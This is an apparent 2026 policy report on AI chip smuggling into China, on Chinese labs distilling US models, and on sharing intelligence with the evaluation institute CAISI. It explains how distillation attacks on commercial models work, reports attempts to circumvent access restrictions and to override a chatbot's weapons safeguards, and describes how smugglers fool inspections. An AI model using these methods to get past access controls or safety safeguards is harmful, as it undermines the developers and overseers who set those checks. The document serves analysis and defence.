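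Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. It converts chips into H100-equivalents, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total at both stages. For diversion, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases. For resale, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each handles. Dealers are fairly easy to find because selling these chips is legal inside China.

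The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gives about 700,000. Combined, they give a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

The table shows how Epoch compares its figures with two others, in H100-equivalents and with 90% ranges.

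| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These three measurements are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. All three also rely on much the same newspaper investigations.

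The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, although one of its notes gives 60% as the upper limit. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at a rate of 10%.

The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the US government was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. This report provides a partial check on Epoch's estimate for 2025. Epoch converts the reported amount into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace, about 176,000 would enter China in a full year, a little over a third of Epoch's estimate. The estimate is plausible only if the newspaper missed most of the trade, which it may well have done.

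### The criminal cases

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's orders ended up there.

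Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, and its model allows for the possibility that none reached China. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records that might show whether officials had mishandled the investigation into the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

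Smaller cases often have better evidence. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal covers 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China. But cases of a few thousand chips hardly change the national total, which depends mostly on two cases that no court had decided when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

Allen testified to the House science committee that smugglers have also deceived inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines before an inspection. Even a successful inspection is therefore weak evidence that the chips are where they should be.

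Buyers also leave records. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reported in November that universities had obtained chips despite being on the US trade blacklist. Such records can identify an end user, which most smuggling cases don't.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent time in a foreign data centre, using chips that never enter China. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates exclude it. Ownership can also hide the arrangement. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

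The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule against Chinese remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia was then under scrutiny over an alleged Chinese spying operation. The rule requires companies to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. It also requires one for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

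The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster would have been at 2.7 times the threshold. A company that stayed just under the threshold could still repeat the V3 run, but the run would take about five months instead of 57 days.

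The rule could also become a source of intelligence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. From their applications, the bureau should learn how much computing capacity each company rents, which outsiders can now only guess. Some operators may dispute that they need a licence, since Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

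Direct sales follow a different policy. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most advanced type of chip. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the formal conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. Deccan Herald reported that shipments were still stalled in February.

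### The dispute over DeepSeek's and Moonshot's chips

In 2025, the argument over DeepSeek was about whether it had obtained H100s, but the argument has since shifted to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries that permitted the sale, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. They reportedly favoured eight-chip servers, which are small and easier to move.

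According to The Decoder, Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up on reports of possible smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that the company called the smuggling claims far-fetched. Nvidia's lack of evidence shows little unless its checks are good, and *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had since found gaps in those checks.

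A senior US official made a similar claim in February 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by Arab News, the official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips before releasing the model, and would not say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

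The official's statement may not be independent of The Information's report, since both could come from the same people. If the statement is true, it shows how early intelligence about chips can come. The official spoke more than a month before DeepSeek released V4 in April, while CAISI assessed V4 Pro after the release. But the statement was incomplete as a warning, because the official named a laboratory and its hardware without saying what the model could do.

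The absence of sanctions doesn't settle the matter either. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The US government has made a similar claim about Moonshot, saying that the company bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The two methods leave different traces. An estimate of smuggling would leave out the rented time and would include the purchased systems only if they entered China.

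In November 2026 researchers reported a new kind of evidence, traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that the companies may have had access through overseas data centres. A trace can indicate the type of chip but not where it was, so it can't distinguish a smuggled Blackwell from a rented one. If DeepSeek and others remove the signs, as an official predicted, a model without traces wouldn't prove that its developer had used other chips.

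### Who collects evidence about chips

Customs services hold declarations of what crosses a border, but smugglers falsify them. CNAS describes shipments relabelled as tea or toys. Even an accurate declaration may list only servers, without naming the chips inside.

Chip makers and server makers know more because they have sales records, serial numbers and sometimes the right to inspect. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap of 50,000 chips. In another case, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia's own staff carried out an inspection. But chip and server makers lose sales if they check too closely, and the bureau has no routine way to follow a chip through later owners abroad. CNAS therefore proposed that exporters and owners notify the bureau whenever they export or transfer a controlled chip.

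Satellite pictures show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply. The power supply limits how many chips the site can run. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. Pictures can't show which chips are inside, who uses them or whether the racks are full. Neither CNAS nor Epoch based its smuggling estimate on satellite pictures. Pictures could not settle the dispute over Inner Mongolia either, because they could show that a data centre was there but not that it contained Blackwells.

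Informants can supply details that records omit. Journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, and according to Allen each provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS wants Congress to pay for such tips, as the US financial regulator does. But a smuggler who talks to a reporter may exaggerate to attract customers, and a reward would give other people a reason to exaggerate too.

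Intelligence agencies can intercept a broker's messages or recruit someone inside a data centre. Either could link a particular shipment to a particular laboratory, a connection the other sources rarely reveal.

### What location checks would add

A location check shows roughly where a chip is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Inner Mongolia would take at least about 40 milliseconds.

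Smugglers could not pass such a check with copied serial numbers, because they cannot copy the secret key in the chip. The check would also give the bureau a list of the chips that had stopped responding and the companies that had bought them. CNAS suggests requiring regular checks as a condition of export licences. The government's 2025 action plan only calls for exploring the idea. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that Nvidia is developing a tracking feature for Blackwell and later chips.

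A chip that failed to respond might be in China, broken or switched off. Chips already smuggled might never receive the software. The checks would also not detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia used by a Beijing laboratory would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. They would help most if the bureau combined them with the new licences, which should identify the users.

### From chips to capability

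Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek's V3 is a good test of how much chip counts reveal about capability. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as V3, but used 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million), as Willison pointed out when V3 appeared. An analyst with only those figures would have expected Llama to be far stronger. Yet V3 performed comparably to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading American models of 2024. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy commented that models of this level were supposed to need closer to 16,000 chips.

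The number of active parameters explains nearly all of the difference. Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses only 37 billion, and 405 ÷ 37 is also about 11. Meta's and DeepSeek's chips performed about the same number of operations per hour. DeepSeek saved compute through the model's design, so even a perfect inventory of its chips would not have revealed the saving.

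Nvidia's technical help also let DeepSeek get more out of its hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes Nvidia records attributing this to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800 chip. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told the House Select Committee that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency largely out of necessity. They also store numbers in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs, and distil American models.

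Chinese chips complicate the count further. According to Chan, they made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei. Huawei was expected to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. For training, Nvidia's chips were still much more important in early 2025. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was public, and only two had used Chinese chips. That may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as increasingly powering Chinese models.

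Huawei chips can help a laboratory that trains only on Nvidia chips. If the laboratory moves its chatbot to Huawei chips, it can train its next model on the Nvidia chips the chatbot was using, without buying more. DeepSeek may have prepared for this with V4, since Reuters reported that it had given Huawei, but not Nvidia, an early copy so that Huawei could adapt its software.

Mahmood (2026) testified in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that experiments use the vast majority of computing power at many frontier developers. If a laboratory with 50,000 chips uses half of them to serve customers and four fifths of the rest for experiments, only 5,000 remain for the final training run. An analyst who assumed that all 50,000 were training one model would overestimate the model's training compute tenfold.

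Chip counts are more useful for ruling things out. A laboratory with only 2,048 H800s could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B in a few months, because at Meta's speed it would have needed about 21 months. DeepSeek's experience suggests that efficiency has not removed this limit. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek identified the compute for pre-training, the long first stage of training, as its bottleneck in catching up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst should therefore worry if DeepSeek obtains a large new supply of Blackwells, even though the analyst could not tell from the supply when the next model will appear or what it will be able to do.

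### Whether the bureau and CAISI share findings

In June 2025 CNAS urged the intelligence agencies to make export enforcement a top priority and to form a joint analysis team with the Commerce Department. It also described Commerce's export control bureau as under-resourced. The likely profits from three smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget for export controls. In July the White House's AI action plan told Commerce to work with intelligence officials on chip enforcement, including by watching for new countries through which smugglers might divert chips. Onni Aarne of IAPS welcomed this but warned that the bureau would need more money to act on what it learned.

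In the text that AGORA reproduces, the plan's separate recommendation on intelligence about foreign AI projects includes CAISI but not the bureau. The recommendation on chip enforcement doesn't name CAISI. The plan therefore gave the Commerce Department two links to the intelligence agencies, one for chips and one for models, without connecting them.

No public document shows the bureau sharing chip findings with CAISI, or CAISI sharing test results with the bureau. Both belong to the same department, so officials may share this information informally or in classified form. But nothing public indicates that CAISI knew of the government's information about DeepSeek's Blackwells when it tested V4 Pro.

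Both bodies could benefit from such an exchange. If the bureau had told CAISI in February that a large DeepSeek model was almost ready, CAISI could have prepared its tests and rented its servers in advance. CAISI already downloads the weights of Chinese models, so it could look for traces of Blackwell chips and tell the bureau which developers to investigate.

If the two kinds of findings are brought together, it may be at the White House rather than in the Commerce Department. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule on remote access. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. By then, CAISI's staff were also reporting informally to a White House office.

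## What AI companies learn when rivals copy their models

A laboratory's chips show how large a model it could train, but not which skills it wants the model to have. American AI companies sometimes have evidence of the intended skills. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model on answers from Claude or GPT must first send questions to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose logs record which account sent them, when, how many it sent and what they were about.

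Intelligence agencies have no equivalent record. Requests are encrypted when they cross the internet, so an analyst who intercepted one would normally learn that somebody had contacted an AI company, but not what they had asked. The developer can see the whole request because its model has to process it. Unless the agencies have a source inside the Chinese laboratory, they depend on the developers for this evidence.

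### How copying works

To distil a model, a laboratory writes a large number of prompts, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(answer | prompt)

where P(answer | prompt) is the probability that the weaker model gives to the stronger model's answer, and the sum covers every prompt and answer collected. The loss falls as the weaker model becomes more likely to answer as the stronger one did. Only the prompts that the laboratory sent enter the sum, so it has to ask about each skill it wants, and the developer can read its priorities from the requests.

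Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" and that the government objects to large-scale covert copying. The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China.

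A laboratory can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers or write practice tasks for it. The laboratory then trains its model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. A model trained this way can do more than imitate, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That might be true of a laboratory that only imitates, but it may not be true of one that also uses reinforcement learning in this way.

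### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on 12 February 2026. The letter said that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and written code to collect the outputs of US models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that OpenAI described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. This part of the letter matters most for safety, but a laboratory might send such requests to compare safeguards as well as to collect the answers.

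Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that the company called fraudulent. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three laboratories.

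The three companies wanted different capabilities. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also wanted these, plus data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. DeepSeek asked for step-by-step reasoning, grades, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the reworded questions to train its own models to avoid censored topics. CAISI had found a lean towards the party's narratives in DeepSeek's weights but could not tell from them how it got there. If Anthropic is right, its logs show one way DeepSeek trained its models to handle such subjects.

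Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It based them on network addresses and technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Google has reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Mahmood testified that xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

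### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six China-based companies of copying US AI models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies dated the copying from at least late 2024 and put its scale at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. They called copying the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it.

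| Company | Period | US models copied | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, agent functions, and legal and creative writing, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation, for Qwen |
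| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT models | Coding and agent functions, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of output |

The DeepSeek entry contains an error. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Neither could have helped train the original V3 and R1, which DeepSeek had released by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2 of December 2025, but in that case the copying continued beyond the period they give.

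Moonshot's list includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. OpenAI's logs don't cover copies that other people run, so the agencies may have had another source for that entry. The lists are too carelessly compiled to date a particular campaign, though these problems don't clear the companies.

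### The replies from China

DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory.

In July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of copying American models and threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry said that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them, and that some already led the world. The argument about timing is weak, because a laboratory already collecting answers from a rival's models can switch to a new one almost at once. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly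 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning dismissed the September advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations against particular companies, and that no company was publicly known to have done so. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has legal reasons to keep quiet.

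### From requests to capability

The MiniMax case shows how the logs could provide early warning. Anthropic noticed the copying before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic therefore knew which laboratory was copying, which skills it was targeting and that a new model was in preparation. But it didn't publish this until February 2026, after the model was out.

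Heavy copying of one skill is hard to interpret. MiniMax may have requested so much coding because its model was bad at it, or because coding was the main selling point of its next product. Some of the requests may not have been copying, because the agencies write that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

The logs are probably least useful for assessing the skills that most worry the institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI try to block requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, so a laboratory that wants its model to have those skills has to get much of its training data elsewhere. If it trains for them with its own methods, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3, that training doesn't appear in an American company's logs.

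Defending against copying makes intelligence on rivals harder to gather and interpret. A developer that bans the accounts protects its model but can no longer see what the laboratory wants to copy. The agencies also advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. If that works, the laboratory will end up with a worse model than an observer would expect from the number of requests.

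### Kimi K3's uneven results

On 22 July Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). The next day UK AISI and CAISI published K3's cyber results, which were far below those of the best American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects copying with weak hacking skills. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could match the leaders on standard benchmarks and still write exploits badly. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they measured skills that a rival could hardly have copied.

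This explanation fits the results, but so do others. Moonshot may not have trained K3 to write exploits. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of copying on a large scale, yet GLM-5.3 scored nearly twice as high as K3 on ExploitBench. A laboratory that copies can therefore still produce a model with strong hacking skills if it also trains for them separately.

A broader suspicion is that copied models do well on familiar tests and worse on held-out ones, because a model that imitates answers to common kinds of question may not learn the underlying skill. K3's results also provide little evidence on this, since ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws and so isn't held out. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's public and private programming scores fits the suspicion better, but tuning a model to public tests would produce the same gap without any copying.

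A better experiment would test K3 and Claude on new tasks, some that Claude's filters allow and some that they block. If copying explains K3's weakness, K3 should trail Claude much further on the blocked tasks. The testers would also need a comparable model whose developer had not copied Claude, because exploits might be harder for any model to learn than other skills. Such a model might be difficult to find, since six of the main Chinese developers have been accused of copying.

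### How much of China's progress is copying?

The agencies regard copying as the core of the six companies' development strategy. Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security makes the more modest claim that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Moonshot AI's own account, the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, published on the day of K3's release, describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals.

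As a rough estimate, if an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3, so MiniMax's total would be less than 0.2% of that amount and DeepSeek's about 0.002%. Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service, but even ten times as much copying would not replace pre-training.

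Later stages of training need far less data than earlier ones. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared with R1, to teach smaller models to reason. By that standard, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges are useful and 13 million are a great many. Copying could therefore explain much of a model's skill at reasoning or using tools, but little about its size or design. It cannot explain V3's low training compute, which came mainly from the model's design.

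The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. But that data is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic has charged for output from its mid-range models, 300 million tokens would cost $4,500 and 26 billion would cost $390,000. DeepSeek saves mainly by not having to fund the research that the American developers paid for.

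Forecasts of the capability lag depend partly on how much Chinese laboratories rely on copying. If they rely on it heavily, better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI should make them fall further behind, but if they don't, the lag will hardly change. UK AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks shrank in 2026 while the American companies were strengthening their defences, but nobody outside those companies knows how well the defences worked.

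### How far to trust the companies

Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Controls on Chinese rivals would also help its business. The company wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but its post contains conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt, not the logs. It has good reasons to keep customers' data private, but outsiders can't check the attributions without it.

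American developers can also be accused of hypocrisy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. This weakens their moral complaint but is irrelevant to whether MiniMax sent the requests.

The companies have sometimes held back from accusing rivals of copying, even when an accusation would have been easy to make. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT, Axios reported. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude the same day.

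Chinese laboratories probably did collect American models' outputs on a large scale, since several developers have now made similar accusations and three agencies have endorsed them. However, the agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation, because much of its detail is the kind found in developers' logs. There is much less evidence that copying is the core of Chinese AI development.

### From company logs to a public advisory

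OpenAI took its evidence to Congress. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and unnamed "relevant authorities". On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agency heads a memo accusing mainly China-based groups of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would share information about such campaigns and help companies coordinate against them. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the promised measures underwhelming. The advisory followed in September, 197 days after Anthropic's post.

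The agencies wrote the advisory to help American companies detect and stop copying. By then DeepSeek had already released R1, Moonshot had released K3, and MiniMax had released M2. An official would have learned little from the advisory about which dangerous capability would appear next, or when.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI co-wrote the advisory. The only visible link is that it refers readers to guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent body (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*). In Moonshot's case, the institutes' documented role was testing K3. They published their results a day after Kratsios's accusation, but nothing public shows that they had seen the information behind it.

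CAISI could do more with the logs than the advisory's readers can. If Anthropic told it which skills Moonshot had asked about, CAISI could concentrate its private tests on the skills Moonshot hadn't asked about, where familiar benchmarks are most likely to mislead. It could also check the accusation by running K3's weights alongside Claude and looking for the same unusual mistakes. A match would be evidence from a source other than the accusing company or an intelligence agency. It would not prove the accusation, because Claude's answers are widely available online and a laboratory can train on them by accident.

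## How secret intelligence reaches a civilian institute

An AI company can give CAISI its logs whenever it chooses, but an intelligence agency that learns something about a Chinese laboratory must first decide who may read it, where, and in how much detail. Any of those decisions can leave an evaluator without necessary information.

### From a question to an assessment

The US president approves a secret list of intelligence priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates 18 intelligence organisations, uses it to divide their effort among subjects. Work on AI must share limited linguists and satellites with work on Taiwan, Iran and Russia. Within each subject, agencies need specific questions. "How good is Chinese AI?" is too broad to guide collection, but a collector can work on "Has Z.ai trained a successor to GLM-5.3, and how well does it write exploits?"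 Evaluators are well placed to write such questions, but if their institute has no way to submit them, the questions reach collectors only if an analyst thinks of the same ones.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message from an engineer at a Chinese laboratory saying that an unreleased model scored 9 out of 16 on ExploitBench and that the company will publish the weights in six weeks. The information can easily be missed or lost at this stage. Engineers may discuss such things only in person or on an internal network that the NSA can't reach. If the NSA does intercept a message, a translator who has never heard of ExploitBench may leave out the score.

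Analysts then weigh the message against other evidence. Agency rules for written analysis require them to describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions and use fixed terms for probability. "Likely", for example, means a chance of 55 to 80%. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains a bill that would write these rules into law.

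Such rules can't give analysts technical knowledge. GLM-5.3's score rose sharply after Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected its settings. An intercepted score therefore means little unless the analyst knows how many attempts the model had and which harness the laboratory used. If the agency let an evaluator see the message, she would immediately ask about both.

### Clearances, need to know and secure rooms

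American agencies mark a report confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage a leak could do. They also put many intercepts and agents' reports into compartments, each with its own list of readers. A reader needs a security clearance, for which investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past. Normally only US citizens qualify. This is an obstacle for an AI institute, because many of the people who could run its tests are foreign nationals. The Senate Intelligence Committee writes that agencies now clear new staff faster. But it notes that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found serious flaws in the data on how long clearances take.

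To read a particular report, a person needs both a clearance and the agency's agreement that they need the report for official work. This "need to know" rule may be the hardest for CAISI to satisfy, since an official who sees CAISI as a tester of published models could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to know about unpublished ones.

The cleared reader then goes to a secure room with alarms and controlled doors, officially called a sensitive compartmented information facility. Nobody may bring in a phone or take classified notes back to an ordinary desk. This arrangement suits reading briefings better than testing models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers, where typing details of an intercept into a prompt would be a security breach. To use those details, CAISI would need chips on a classified network or a test that didn't reveal them.

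Test results can become secret too, because anyone who paraphrases or builds on classified information has to carry over its classification marking. If an intercept led CAISI to test a model's skill against one brand of router, publishing the result could show Beijing what the NSA had heard. Staff who read compartmented reports also promise to submit related writing for review before they publish it, which would make a 72-hour deadline harder to meet. In June, Hsiao relayed an instruction to stop publishing. If CAISI follows it, it will avoid this difficulty, but the public will lose the benefit of its work.

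Agencies can also mark a report as closed to foreign readers. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. If CAISI staff had held such a report about Moonshot, they could not have told their British colleagues why they wanted to add a particular test.

### The tear line

An agency can reach more readers by writing a tear line, a passage that gives the substance of a secret report without revealing the source or the method, usually at a lower classification. The name comes from printed reports, which a clerk could tear at a line to pass on the lower part.

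In the imaginary case, a cautious tear line might lose most of what the engineer wrote.

| Detail | Full report | Tear line | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company's name | "A Chinese AI company" | Which earlier models to use for comparison |
| Skill | Writing browser exploits | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Which tests to prepare |
| Score | 9 out of 16 on ExploitBench | Nothing | How far the model exceeds earlier ones |
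| Timing | Weights in six weeks | "In the near future" | When to rent servers and how fast to warn defenders |
| Source | An engineer's message | "Credible reporting" | Whether the source had seen the test |

The agency has good reason to cut the score. If only a dozen people in the laboratory knew it, a company that saw a leaked copy would know where to look for the source. The details that fewest people know are often the most useful to an evaluator, so a cautious agency tends to cut the best material first. A better tear line might state that a named company expects to publish a model in the spring with strong exploit-writing skills. That would hide the intercept fairly well and still tell CAISI what to prepare for, but whoever writes it has to know what an evaluator can use.

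Intelligence reports may also omit the names of American companies, because surveillance rules protect the identities of US persons, a category that includes US companies. If the engineer had mentioned training on Claude's answers, the NSA's report might refer only to "a US company", and CAISI would have to ask for the name. The Senate bill would require each agency to have procedures for such requests.

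Each step delays the warning. Suppose the NSA intercepts the message 42 days before the release. If translation takes 5 days, analysis 10 and approval of the tear line 14, CAISI receives the warning 13 days before the release. In that time, it could rent servers and prepare a harness, but it would still have no model to test.

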